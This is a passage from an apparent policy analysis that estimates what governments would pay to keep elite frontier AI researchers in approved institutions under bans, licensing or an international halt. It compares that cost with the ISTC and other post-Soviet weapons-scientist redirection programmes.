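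All three cases would cost little compared with the AI industry's own spending. 宁明亮Seerning puts the capital spending planned by the four largest cloud companies for 2026 at more than $700 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025. The latest plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta add up to roughly $740 billion, mostly for data centres and chips. The three totals equal 0.7% to 2.2% of that amount. Any of these companies could therefore outbid a government for a few dozen people without changing its investment plans much.

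### Adding compute

An approved institution that does frontier work needs chips as well as people, and the chips would probably cost more. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for access to SpaceX's Colossus computing clusters, according to InterCapital, an investment firm that cites SpaceX's prospectus. That one contract costs $15 billion a year, about the same as the pay bill for all 5,000 researchers. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending on compute at a total rate of $22.4 billion a year.

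The Department of Energy requested $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers at two of its national laboratories, Argonne and Oak Ridge, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed FY 2027 DOE, NRC budgets ask for less*. That is about one-nineteenth of what Anthropic was spending in a year.

A single project could not make good use of all 150 researchers. Luan told Heath that adding people to a frontier project helps less than in almost any other field, because every decision about training a model affects all the others. The best teams are small and have a lot of compute.

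Suppose a government project employs 50 of the 150 and buys as much compute as Anthropic. It would spend $3.1 billion a year on researchers and $22.4 billion on compute, so matching market pay would account for only 12% of its budget. Employing the other 100 elsewhere would cost $6.3 billion a year, which the government would have to justify as a way of keeping them out of unapproved work.

A government that moves researchers to other work can avoid most of the compute bill, but it may have to pay them more to give up large experiments. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that Mark Zuckerberg has said having the most compute per researcher helps Meta attract the best people.

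### How the bill could grow

The estimate so far assumes that the government could hire at today's pay, but trying to hire every elite researcher would probably push pay up. Meta's offers in 2025 raised pay even for people it never hired, because OpenAI adjusted its own pay in response. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* describes how Meta's rivals then poached from Meta and from each other, which pushed pay up further.

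A government trying to hire all 150 would have a larger effect, because each person it hired would make the rest scarcer and more valuable to companies. Suppose the annual pay needed rises steadily from $30 million for the first researcher to $200 million for the last. If the government can pay each person the least they would accept, it spends about $17 billion a year. If the researchers compare offers and all insist on the highest, it spends $30 billion a year. The government could limit this by hiring fewer people or by using the law to remove competing bidders.

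Employers have to keep bidding for researchers after hiring them. Meta lost 785 research scientists in one year and hired 778 in the same year. If researchers left an approved institution at Meta's rate of 19% a year, 28 or 29 of the 150 would leave in the first year, and the government would have to outbid companies again to get them back.

Newcomers are a harder problem. Luan said that some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier. If another 150 people reach the same standard every four years, the government would have to add 37 or 38 a year, and its annual bill would rise by $2.3 billion each year. After ten years it would be paying 525 people almost $33 billion a year. High pay would also draw more students into the field.

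The total would level off if researchers' knowledge became outdated. If a person stopped being dangerous after five years away from the frontier, the government could stop paying them, and its payroll would level off at about 190 people and $11.7 billion a year. But the reason for overseeing researchers is that dangerous models might become cheap to train, and in that case knowledge several years old might be enough to build one.

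Newcomers learn fastest from experienced colleagues, which would also help the government. Luan thought that junior researchers make a big difference very quickly, but wanted a few people around them who had learned from earlier training runs. If the government hired nearly all of the 150, newcomers would lose most of their teachers, but hiring half probably would not slow them much.

The best researchers may also be easier to replace than their pay suggests. Epoch AI explains the pay gap by the "superstar effect", in which a small difference in ability leads to a large difference in pay. In its example, a laboratory can run ten large experiments at a time, and the best researcher gets insights from three of them while a very good one gets insights from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they find the same two insights, so the company pays a great deal for the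 person who finds the third. A government worried about dangerous models may be almost as concerned about someone who finds two as about someone who finds three. If Epoch AI is right, the 150-person case removes the most expensive people from the market but leaves many who are nearly as good, and a government would do better to spend the same money on a larger group at lower pay.

Paying a few people highly can also create pressure to raise their colleagues' pay. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes a warning that public contests for expensive recruits can leave existing staff feeling undervalued, and that Meta might lose people as a result. In an approved institution with 2,000 support staff, giving each of them another $200,000 a year would cost $400 million, which is small compared with $9.4 billion. Raising the pay of the other 4,850 technical staff in the industry by $1 million each would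 cost $4.85 billion. Other government employees could also seek raises. The US government has roughly two million civilian employees, and an extra $5,000 for each would cost $10 billion, more than the pay of all 150 researchers. Most of them would not expect to be paid like AI researchers, but scientists at the national laboratories might.

Voters could reject this spending even though the country can easily afford it. Employing 150 researchers would cost about $28 a year for each person in the United States, but each researcher would earn 156 times the president's salary of $400,000. Weapons programmes cost more but attract less resentment of this kind, because the money does not go to 150 people whom a newspaper could name.

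Researchers would know that a later government might cancel the scheme. If the chance of cancellation were 20% in each year after the first, a four-year contract would provide just under three years of pay on average. A researcher with no well-paid job to return to would then need about $85 million a year for the contract to have an expected value of $250 million. Paying most of the money in advance would protect researchers from that risk, but they could then leave early.

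## How a ban or license would change the price

The assumed $10 million a year for each of 500 researchers reflects pay under current law. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg told The Information that pay for the best researchers was "still quite small" next to Meta's investment in data centres. The technology writer Siegler quotes him as saying that a company spending hundreds of billions of dollars on compute should do whatever it takes to get the top 50 or 70 people. That spending depends on expected sales. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), investors had only recently become confident that the leading AI companies would take in hundreds of billions a year. A law that stopped companies from training or selling new frontier models would remove much of that revenue and most of the reason to pay researchers so much.

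As 宁明亮Seerning points out, companies pay part of the premium to keep researchers away from rivals, and that part would also shrink once the race ended, even if the researchers were just as skilled. How far pay fell would depend on which other jobs the law still allowed.

### Fewer employers, lower pay

Schubert, Stansbury and Taska (2022), in *Employer Concentration and Outside Options*, use a simple bargaining model:

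pay = β × value of the work + (1 − β) × outside option

Here β is the worker's share of the gain from taking the job, between 0 and 1. The outside option is an average of what other employers pay and what the worker gets if none of them makes an offer, weighted by the chance of each. In the model, an employer does not rehire someone who has just quit. With five equal employers, a worker who quits therefore has a four in five chance of an offer from another employer. With two employers the chance is one in two, and with one it is zero.

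Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher's work is worth $11.5 million a year to a frontier company, that β is one half, and that the researcher could earn $2.5 million outside the field. With five companies, pay is $10 million. With two, it is $8.5 million. The researcher's outside option is then $5.5 million, halfway between $8.5 million at the other company and $2.5 million outside the field, and pay is halfway between that option and $11.5 million. With one company, pay falls to $7 million.

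Schubert and colleagues measured smaller effects in a study of more than 100,000 local labour markets in the United States from 2011 to 2019. Raising employer concentration from a typical level to one higher than in 95% of markets lowered wages by 2.6% on average, and by 7.3% in occupations that people find hard to leave, such as nursing. For bank tellers and others who change occupation easily, the effect was close to zero. Elite researchers could easily find other work, but only at a large pay cut, so they are probably closer to the nurses. A ban would remove almost all employers in frontier AI overnight, which did not happen in any of the markets studied.

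The technology industry also provides evidence. From at least 2005 to 2009, Adobe, Apple, eBay, Google, Intel, Intuit, Lucasfilm and Pixar had secret pairwise "no-poach" agreements not to recruit each other's staff. When Steve Jobs of Apple complained about a Google recruiter, Google's Eric Schmidt replied that the company would fire her within the hour. A US Department of Justice investigation ended the agreements.

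*Policy Brief* (Gibson, 2021) uses pay reports from the website Glassdoor to compare the eight companies with others, such as Amazon and Microsoft, during and after the agreements. Salaries at the eight were about 5% lower while the agreements lasted and took until 2012 to catch up. Stock bonuses were about 40% lower, but the data on them are much less complete. *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* (Gibson, 2024) revises the salary effect to 5.6%.

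The stock figure matters more for AI researchers, because about two-thirds of pay at the frontier companies is in shares. If a researcher on $10 million lost 5% of the cash and 40% of the shares, pay would fall to about $7.2 million, and 500 people would cost $3.6 billion a year instead of $5 billion. The effect on ordinary engineers is a weak guide to the effect on elite researchers. But the engineers could still move to Amazon or Microsoft, so the agreements removed only some of the competing employers.

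Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe settled the workers' lawsuit for $415 million, and the remaining defendants paid $20 million. Gibson first estimated the lost salaries at $2.7 billion. The Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction* gives a later figure of at least $3.1 billion, or around $28,000 per worker over five years. By that figure, the companies paid back about a seventh of what they had saved on salaries alone. A few licensed AI companies would have the same incentive to hold down pay and would find it easy to coordinate. Since 2016 the Department of Justice has said it will prosecute such agreements as crimes, so a government that wanted the companies to do this would probably need a new law.

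### The same 500 people under four regimes

| Regime | Best alternative to the approved job | Pay needed per person | Cost per year for 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Another frontier company | $10 million | $5 billion |
| Two licensed companies | The other licensed company | $8.5 million | $4.25 billion |
| Ban in one country | A foreign laboratory, or finance for those who will not move | $8 million or $2.5 million | $2.1 billion to $4 billion |
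| International halt | Quantitative finance | $2.5 million | $1.25 billion |

These figures exclude administration, which adds $0.1 billion in each case, and assume that, apart from pay, the approved job is as attractive as the alternative.

The $2.5 million figure is based on pay at trading firms that hire people with similar mathematical and programming skills. Jane Street paid its employees an average of $2.68 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street’s Pay Pool More Than Doubled to $9.4 Billion in 2025* (2026). Citadel Securities paid an average of about $2 million, according to eFinancialCareers' *Morning Coffee*. Both averages include support staff, so an elite researcher might earn more. But trading pay follows profits, so Jane Street's pay bill could fall as quickly as it rose.

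Ordinary software work pays less. Even at Meta, a typical research scientist probably earns around $1 million a year, including shares and bonuses, and at that rate 500 people would cost $500 million a year. Smaller companies compete for engineers with much smaller sums. The startup Serval, which is trying to fill 100 engineering jobs, offers a $30,000 signing bonus, according to Main Street Independent's *Companies pay big bonuses and premiums to win AI-skilled workers* (2026).

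Finance firms could probably hire 500 researchers, but not 5,000 at the same pay. Jane Street has about 3,500 staff, judging by its figures. If thousands of AI researchers applied to trading firms in the same month, most would end up in software jobs or accept lower pay.

Licensing companies would not necessarily make researchers cheaper. The $8.5 million figure is based on the assumption that a researcher's work is worth as much to a licensed company as it was before. If two companies divided a market that five had shared, each might earn much more from a better model. If a researcher's work became worth $20 million a year to each company, the same formula would put pay at $14.2 million, or $7.1 billion for all 500 researchers. The companies would pay most of this, but a government laboratory would have to match their pay for each researcher it employed.

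A single employer would have more power over pay. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the United States and its allies could train frontier models in one joint public-private project. Pay there would be $7 million if researchers bargained as the model assumes. If the project made one offer and refused to negotiate, it could pay just over $2.5 million, though it might have to pay more to the few people it could not do without.

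Pay might also take years to adjust. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) finds that the main obstacle to requiring government approval for AI models in the United States would be the limits on how agencies make rules. Classifying the research as secret would have to pass the narrow legal test for stopping speech in advance. While a legal challenge was in court, companies would have good reason to keep their researchers in case the government lost.

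The effect of a national ban on pay depends on whether the richest companies hiring researchers are based in that country. If Britain banned frontier work, its researchers could still join American companies for $10 million. If the United States banned it, the richest companies would stop bidding for researchers unless they moved the work abroad. OpenAI's London office is already its largest research centre outside the United States, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026). Some American researchers could therefore move to London without changing employer, unless the ban also covered subsidiaries or the government stopped people from leaving.

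Suppose foreign laboratories offer $10 million a year, and a researcher would give up $2 million of that to stay at home. Keeping that person costs $8 million a year. If 150 of the 500 would emigrate and the rest would go into finance, the government could in principle pay each person the least they would accept, for about $2.1 billion. But anyone can claim to have an offer from abroad. If the government cannot tell who would actually emigrate and pays everyone $8 million, it would spend $4 billion.

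**An international halt.** When no participating country allows frontier work, researchers also lose the foreign offer. Some AI jobs would remain, since the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would still allow narrow AI for particular applications. Semafor describes another proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, under which the United States and China would pause frontier research for a couple of years while existing AI continued to drive economic growth.

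A company running existing models for hundreds of millions of customers would still want people who could make them cheaper to run. If that work stayed legal and 100 of the 500 researchers could earn $10 million a year from it, the total would rise from $1.25 billion to $2 billion. Pay would also stay high during a short pause, because companies would keep their best researchers for when it ended. The same is true of plans to slow development without stopping it, such as those in *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress.

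Much of the $1.25 billion might be unnecessary. If a halt removed all the frontier jobs, most researchers would go into finance or software without government payments. The government would need the money only to keep them in approved institutions, where it could supervise them and use their skills. If regular interviews were enough, it could let them work at trading firms and pay each of them $100,000 a year to cooperate, which would cost $50 million a year.

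### What could keep the price up

A halt would put thousands of researchers out of work at about the same time, and some would start companies. Investors would mostly avoid illegal companies, which would be enough to stop those companies while training costs billions. If training became cheap, founders might not need investors. According to press reports, at least 400 early Anthropic employees were expected to be worth $100 million or more each after the company's listing. The 16-chip cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored costs about 0.5% of $100 million. No salary would reliably keep someone that rich from continuing frontier work if they wanted to.

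Most new companies would probably be legal and work on applications. Researchers scattered among small firms would make slower progress than they did together at a well-funded laboratory. But the government might have more organisations to watch. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) counts people and organisations as high-risk if, for instance, their legitimate work resembles prohibited research or they have the expertise and resources to do it. Many startups founded by former frontier researchers would fit that description, and 200 of them would be harder to supervise than five large companies.

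Cheap training would also let a covert project pay researchers more. A project that needed as much compute as Anthropic would cost over $20 billion a year before it hired anyone. If 16 chips were enough, a backer with $100.5 million could spend $500,000 on chips and offer five researchers $20 million each.

Whether anyone accepts depends on the risk. Suppose a researcher sees an even chance of being caught, would lose the pay if caught, and considers the punishment as bad as losing $15 million. The $20 million offer is then worth $2.5 million to them (half of $20 million, minus half of $15 million), the same as a job in finance. If the chance of being caught is only one in four, the offer is worth $11.25 million. Paying all 500 researchers that much would cost $5.6 billion a year, more than hiring them without a ban.

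Most researchers presumably would not join an illegal project for any sum, but the backer needs only five. If the government could identify 20 people who might join, outbidding the covert offer for them would add just $175 million a year to the cost of the halt. But paying people because they might break the law would encourage others to seem willing to break it. Raising the chance of detection would probably be a better use of the money.

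Compensating employees for lost equity could cost much more than paying salaries. Anthropic's employees were due to hold shares worth about $212 billion at its listing. If a halt halved the share price, they would lose $106 billion, about 85 times the yearly cost of employing the 500 researchers in finance-level jobs. American courts rarely order compensation when a regulation lowers the value of a business without taking its property, so most claims would probably fail. Companies and their staff could still demand money in return for not fighting the law. Compensating Anthropic's employees for a tenth of their loss would cost $10.6 billion.

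A government could answer such claims by pointing out that technology workers already accept the risk of losing their equity. Google paid $2.7 billion to license technology from the startup Character.AI and hired its founders, and the startup filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. 宁明亮Seerning explains that investors are paid first in such deals, so ordinary employees may get little for their options.

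A fall in share prices would also make researchers cheaper to hire. Someone who would have needed a $12 million buyout for unvested shares might need only $2 million after a ban. A government planning both a ban and a hiring programme would save money by announcing the ban first, but researchers who lost $10 million because of the ban might not want to work for that government.

### When AI does the research

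All these prices assume that human researchers remain scarce. The independent evaluator METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks, using internal data and staff interviews. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports METR's finding that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined index of tests. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions about the tests' difficulty. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. It also concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change, but the public report omits the evidence.

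Largely because of METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human team with no AI. Researchers' pay could rise or fall as that point approaches. Companies can use humans and AI together, so a researcher's pay depends on how much they add to the AI's work.

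Suppose a research cycle takes ten days, eight for coding and running experiments and two for a person to decide what to try next. Someone who makes those decisions in a day and a half shortens the cycle by 5%. If AI then cuts the eight days to half a day, the cycle takes two and a half days, and the same person shortens it by 20%. Automating most of the other work has made their judgement four times as valuable. They lose this advantage once AI makes the decisions equally well.

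Average researchers may lose their pay premium first. Lifland and colleagues selected the runs of their forecasting model that matched METR's estimate. In the median run, AI was already about as good as a median researcher at choosing promising experiments ("research taste") by September 2026. If that is right, total pay for 5,000 technical staff could fall while the best 150 became more expensive.

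Companies have not stopped hiring yet. The profile data cited by 宁明亮Seerning show that the number of researchers at Anthropic grew by about 150% in the year to August 2026, when its models were improving unusually fast. Revenue growth may explain much of that hiring, but it still suggests that AI has so far made researchers more useful to companies, or at least has not replaced them.

Researchers' fallback jobs are also at risk. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. By November the group also saw a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. If that happened, pay in software and trading would probably fall too, and 500 researchers would cost very little to keep. By then, as Barnett argues, controls on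 human researchers would achieve much less, and the government would need to control models and chips.

A halt that came early enough could keep human expertise scarce, and the government might then have to keep paying for as long as the halt lasted. At $1.25 billion a year, 20 years would cost $25 billion.

Without a halt, researchers who expect AI to replace them might accept less each year in return for a long contract. Someone who expects to earn $10 million next year and $1 million in each of the following three years, or $13 million in total, might take a guaranteed $3.25 million a year for four years. Employing all 500 on these terms would cost $1.6 billion a year instead of $5 billion. But if market pay stayed at $10 million, many would want to leave after the first year, and the government would have to raise their pay or find a way to hold them to the contract.

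## Why the post-Soviet programs were cheap

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States, Europe and Japan set up several *redirection programmes*, which paid people with dangerous expertise to do other work. The main one was the ISTC in Moscow, which the MIRI draft agreement cites as a precedent. It paid weapons scientists about $20 a day for civilian research, to make them less tempted to sell their skills to countries such as Iran, Iraq or North Korea. A full year at that rate cost less than an average Anthropic employee costs in one working day.

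### From proposal to payment

A project began with a team at a research institute, who proposed some civilian research. Their own government had to approve the proposal and certify which of them were senior weapons scientists. The ISTC then passed it to the funding governments, and each decided for itself what to pay for. This gave the home government a veto. Four biological weapons institutes under the Russian Ministry of Defense never submitted a proposal, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), so the State Department could not reach their scientists. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress.)

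The United States reviewed about 1,000 proposals a year. Officials checked whether a project conflicted with American policy, outside scientists judged the research, and another group looked for military uses. The reviewers rejected a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because it could also have launched several warheads. The State Department normally wanted at least half of a team to be senior weapons scientists. It didn't have enough money to fund every good proposal. Of the 148 it reviewed for a meeting in March 2001, 92 met its criteria and it funded 31.

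Scientists on a project filled in timesheets, and their institute sent the ISTC a financial report every quarter. After checking the report, the ISTC paid each person's grant straight into a personal bank account, tax-free. The institute could charge no more than 10% of the project's cost for overheads such as heating. Direct payment kept most of the money away from institute directors, but they could still benefit from it indirectly. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) points out that a director could cut the ordinary pay of someone who had a grant, to keep incomes at the institute roughly equal.

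ISTC staff, most of them Russian, spent at least one day at the institute during each project. They interviewed scientists in confidence, compared timesheets with the financial reports and looked at the results. American auditors carried out another 84 checks in 1999 and 2000. Most of the problems were small. Officials at the sister centre in Ukraine told GAO that the worst violation they had found was by a scientist who charged for time spent in hospital and paid the money back.

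However, the institutes had 20 to 35 days' notice of a visit, and nobody could check what the scientists did with the rest of their time. The agreements left Russian scientists free to continue nuclear weapons research for their institutes. This unmonitored time would matter more with AI researchers, at least if a small cluster of chips were enough to train a dangerous model.

### What each scientist cost

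Senior scientists received $20 to $22 a day for at most 220 days a year, so full-time work paid between $4,400 and $4,840 a year. But of the 6,544 senior scientists on State Department projects in 2000, only 207 worked 200 days or more, and three-quarters worked 100 days or less. GAO's breakdown implies an average of roughly 70 days, or about $1,500 in pay.

Between 1994 and March 2001, donors gave $328.5 million to projects at the ISTC and the Ukrainian centre. The United States provided 48% of this, the European Union 32% and Japan 11%. The projects employed about 21,000 senior scientists, which comes to $15,600 each over seven years. The scientists received less than that, because the projects also used the money to pay junior colleagues and to buy computers, laboratory supplies and travel.

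*Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (Alessi and Lehman, 1998) reports that by mid-1998 the ISTC alone had committed nearly $175 million to projects involving 21,000 scientists and engineers of all ranks, or about $8,300 each. The average project lasted 30 months, so each person cost about $3,300 a year. Alessi and Lehman had each represented the United States or chaired the board at the ISTC, so they were hardly neutral, but their numbers are consistent with GAO's.

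Full salaries would still have been cheap by the standards of AI. Officials at the centres estimated that the Soviet Union had 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists when it collapsed. Paying all of them the full-time rate would have cost between $132 million and $363 million a year. Six AI researchers at Matt Deitke's reported rate would earn more than the higher figure. The ISTC actually spent a little over $1 billion over 17 years, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits $1Bln Aid for Weapons Program* (2011). That sum would pay 150 researchers at Deitke's rate for less than six weeks.

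These totals leave out some costs, though not enough to change the comparison much. Running the two centres cost about $6.3 million in 2001, and American national laboratories donated staff time to review proposals.

### The sister programmes

The Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, based in Kyiv, existed partly because Ukraine was reluctant to join a centre in Moscow. It worked in much the same way and accounted for $45.3 million of the $328.5 million.

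The US Department of Energy ran two programs of its own. Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP), which began in 1994, also paid scientists directly, but it looked for research that American companies would help fund and that might lead to permanent jobs. It had committed about $110 million by the end of 2000. The Nuclear Cities Initiative tried to create civilian jobs in the closed towns where Russia designed and built its nuclear weapons, but did not pay scientists directly. It had committed about $16 million by the same date and ended in 2006, when the agreement behind it expired.

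The financier George Soros moved faster than any government. In December 1992 he announced a $100 million International Science Foundation for basic scientists, whether or not they had worked on weapons. Four months after inviting applications, it was handing out $500 in cash to each of more than 26,000 people, about $13 million in all. According to Ina Ganguli's *Saving Soviet Science* (2011), $500 was roughly a year's salary for a scientist at the time. The foundation also ran larger competitions. Webb's *Societies Aid in Large Scale Effort to Support Russian Science* reports that one was due to divide $45 million to $50 million among about 900 proposals. Soros meant the foundation's support as a stopgap until other donors took over, but according to Gwynne's *George Soros Reduces Scope Of His International Science Foundation*, they did not follow with permanent grants. The foundation stopped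 making grants in 1996.

### Why little money went far

The grants were small in dollars but far more than the scientists could otherwise earn. The National Research Council repeatedly heard in the mid-1990s that a mid-level researcher earned about $100 a month, and institutes often failed to pay even that for months at a time. A month of full-time work at the ISTC's later rate paid more than $400. A proportionally equal offer to an AI researcher earning $10 million a year would be over $40 million a year.

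The grants also paid for research that institutes could barely fund themselves. At the Ioffe Institute, a physics laboratory in St Petersburg, the share of the budget spent on research and equipment fell from 40% to 50% in 1991 to 5% to 7% in 1995, because salaries and utilities took nearly all the money. The director thought the whole budget had shrunk to about 5% of its 1991 value. For a physicist there, a project that paid for instruments and conference travel was better than the existing job in almost every way, so donors had no drawbacks to compensate for. An AI researcher who left a frontier company, by contrast, would usually be moving to a less well-equipped laboratory.

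Few of the other jobs available used a weapons scientist's training. Employment of research specialists in the former Soviet Union fell by 44% between 1989 and 1993, and most of those who left science took up business or other work in their own country. Emigration was much rarer. Slightly more than 2,000 people a year left the science sector for other countries in the early 1990s, according to Russian statistics cited by the National Research Council. Of 35,000 emigrants from all sectors in the second half of 1992, only 74 had a research degree. At Arzamas-16, one of Russia's two nuclear weapons design laboratories, the government seemed to let hardly anyone go abroad.

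The best scientists had more choice, and many emigrated. The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran found that over 1,000 Soviet mathematicians moved abroad after the collapse, according to Harvard University's *After the Cold War*. Ganguli's *Who Leaves and Who Stays?*, a study of more than 15,000 Russian scientists, found that the emigrants were younger and more productive than those who stayed.

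The donors did not mind if scientists moved to the West, because a bioweapons expert in Boston was no use to Iran. They therefore never had to outbid American universities. A government trying to keep AI researchers in approved institutions would often have to outbid well-funded laboratories abroad, because a move to one could be what it wanted to prevent.

Russia also paid part of the cost. According to Alessi and Lehman, it covered the scientists' housing and health benefits and the upkeep of their institutes, and it exempted their grants from tax. The exemption made the donors' dollars go further because Russia bore the lost revenue. The United States could not save money by exempting its own employees, since it would lose in tax whatever it saved in pay.

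### What the evidence shows about proliferation

It is hard to tell whether the programmes prevented anything, because the event they were meant to prevent was rare and usually secret. A few suspicious cases came to light. In 1996 Russian authorities arrested a scientist who had worked in Krasnoyarsk, on charges of making radioactive material and smuggling it abroad. *Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer 2000) recounts that in 1998 American journalists found Iranian officials' business cards at former bioweapons institutes near Moscow.

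Scientists could also pass on what they knew without emigrating. Russia closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg in 1998, and Parrish and Robinson (2000) thought such training had become a larger part of the problem than emigration. There were too few cases to compare people with and without grants, so researchers measured other things.

The National Research Council's 1996 assessment relied on visits and interviews. Committee members went to 13 institutes, met about 100 scientists and concluded that the ISTC had given them worthwhile civilian work. This is good evidence that the money arrived and the research was real, but weak evidence about proliferation, because grant recipients have an incentive to praise their grants and the committee had no comparison group. *Future ISTC Objectives and Goals*, a chapter of the same assessment, notes that the feared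 exodus of weapons scientists had not occurred. It gives the ISTC part of the credit, along with Russian controls and the scientists' loyalty to their country, but the committee could not separate the effects of the three.

GAO's 2001 audit looked at 35 projects at nine institutes and found that the centres followed their own monitoring rules. It also showed that the State Department knew little about the people it was trying to reach. By the end of 2000, the United States had paid for the work of about 9,700 senior scientists, between 12% and 32% of the total, depending on the estimate used. The State Department replied that all the donors together had probably reached about half, but its evidence was anecdotal.

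The best direct evidence on scientists' intentions is a survey of more than 600 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes, which Ball and Gerber (2005) published in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*. They wrote in PONARS Eurasia's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* that, for years before publishing the survey, they had seen no evidence that the programmes worked. About a fifth of the scientists said they would consider working in a "rogue" state. The share was 12% among those who had received a Western grant and 25% among the rest, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a talk by Ball.

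If the grants caused that whole difference, and each cost the ISTC's average of $8,300, then changing one person's mind cost about $64,000. The true effect is probably smaller. People who apply for Western grants may already feel closer to the West, and reviewers may choose people who seem reliable. Saying that one would consider a job in Iran is also very different from taking one. The survey missed much of the nuclear workforce that the ISTC mainly supported, because Russia's atomic energy ministry kept the survey's researchers out of its institutes. The State Department funded both the grants and the survey. I still expect the real effect to be above zero, since it makes sense that people short of money would be more open to job offers.

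Even a successful programme leaves some people open to offers from elsewhere. If 12% of the ISTC's 21,000 participants had stayed open to them, that would be about 2,500 people. The National Research Council warned that one or two could do serious damage, citing Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. The same share of 150 elite AI researchers would be 18 people, and a covert project might need only five.

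Ganguli's study of the Soros grants has the strongest design, though it covers basic scientists, not weapons scientists. To qualify for $500, a scientist needed three papers in listed journals between 1988 and 1993. Ganguli compared scientists whose earliest relevant paper came out in 1988, just in time to count, with similar scientists whose paper came out slightly too early. Those who just missed the cutoff published 3.5 papers each between 1994 and 2002, and the grant added 4.8. It also raised the share still publishing in 1998–2002 by 40 percentage points, from about half. These effects are large for $500, but the estimates depend on a small part of the sample, because meeting the cutoff raised the chance of having a grant by only 15 percentage points.

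The Moscow results are more useful for AI. Salaries and career options were better there, and the grant had no detectable effect on whether scientists stayed in science. Ganguli found no significant effect on emigration overall, but the grant lowered it by 32 points among Moscow scientists who kept publishing. About 2,000 leading scientists also received $1,000 to share among their research teams, and this grant made the leaders 5.7 points more likely to emigrate, probably because it kept them productive and therefore attractive to foreign universities. An approved institution that keeps AI researchers at the frontier would likewise keep them valuable to its competitors.

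*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017) concludes that grants can have high returns when funding is low relative to the number of skilled people. Frontier AI is in the opposite situation, with a great deal of money available for very few people.

### Criticisms and replies

One complaint was that much of the money went to the wrong people. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined the Energy Department's IPP and found complete payment records for 97 projects with 6,453 participants. Of these participants, 54% claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction, and they received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid out. About 15% of the participants were born in 1970 or later, making them at most 21 when the Soviet Union collapsed.

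The figure of 54% may be too high, because it relies on what people said about their own backgrounds. Russia refused to provide scientists' CVs, and some American laboratory officials believed that Russian law forbade them to ask about a person's background. There were also reasons to include people without weapons experience. Alessi and Lehman argue that weapons scientists needed colleagues who knew the civilian fields they were moving into, and officials at one American laboratory told GAO that older scientists can pass weapons expertise on to younger ones. That last argument would also justify paying every later generation.

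In the ISTC's early years, only 7% of its scientists had worked on chemical or biological weapons, which the National Research Council considered too few for the size of the threat.

A more serious charge is that the money kept weapons institutes alive. Officials at 10 of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes that GAO interviewed said IPP money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, told The Moscow Times that supporting such institutes had probably undone whatever good the ISTC did. The National Research Council had found no evidence that ISTC grants paid for military work, but a grant that covers half of a scientist's time still leaves the institute with more of its own money to spend on weapons.

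Defenders replied that the ISTC was meant to stop expertise from spreading and had never promised to end Russian weapons research. Kevin Ryan, a retired American general, added in 2011 that Russia's military institutes posed little threat compared with those of Iran or North Korea. That argument has looked much weaker since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. An AI company could similarly let a government pay for its safety research while it spent its own money on larger models.

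The programmes were also hard to end. The United States originally planned to phase out its ISTC funding within five to seven years, but the National Research Council's committee advised it to continue until 2003 and probably longer, because conditions at the weapons laboratories were still bad. The State Department later set criteria for deciding when an institute no longer needed help, such as paying salaries on time and having other sources of income. The Energy Department had no such test. In 2007 it was supporting 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department considered ready to manage alone, and it had expanded its programme into Iraq and Libya. It rejected GAO's call to reassess the whole programme, saying its own reviews had already shown a continuing need, but a senior Russian atomic energy official told GAO that the economy was strong and the scientists were no longer a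 risk.

In August 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev's office announced that Russia would leave the ISTC. At the time, 355 Russian projects worth about $155 million were still open. Sergei Kislyak, the ambassador who had negotiated the centre's creation, said it had accomplished its mission. By then Russia was one of the world's largest economies and found foreign aid embarrassing. Its security service also worried that scientists might let secrets slip to their American partners, a fear Russian critics had voiced since 1992.

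As the economy recovered, ordinary jobs paid better, so rogue states' offers became less tempting and the grants less necessary. In AI, the best-paid ordinary jobs are at the frontier companies, so high pay there may keep researchers away from illegal projects while making it more expensive to move them anywhere else.

### How AI researchers' circumstances differ

A halt would bring AI researchers closer to the position of Soviet weapons scientists, but it would not make them poor. The $2.5 million a year they might earn in finance is more than 500 times a full-time ISTC grant, and many of them already own valuable shares.

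An AI program would be cheaper in one respect, because it would have to cover hundreds or thousands of people, while the Soviet Union left behind tens of thousands.

| Condition | Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s | Elite AI researchers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
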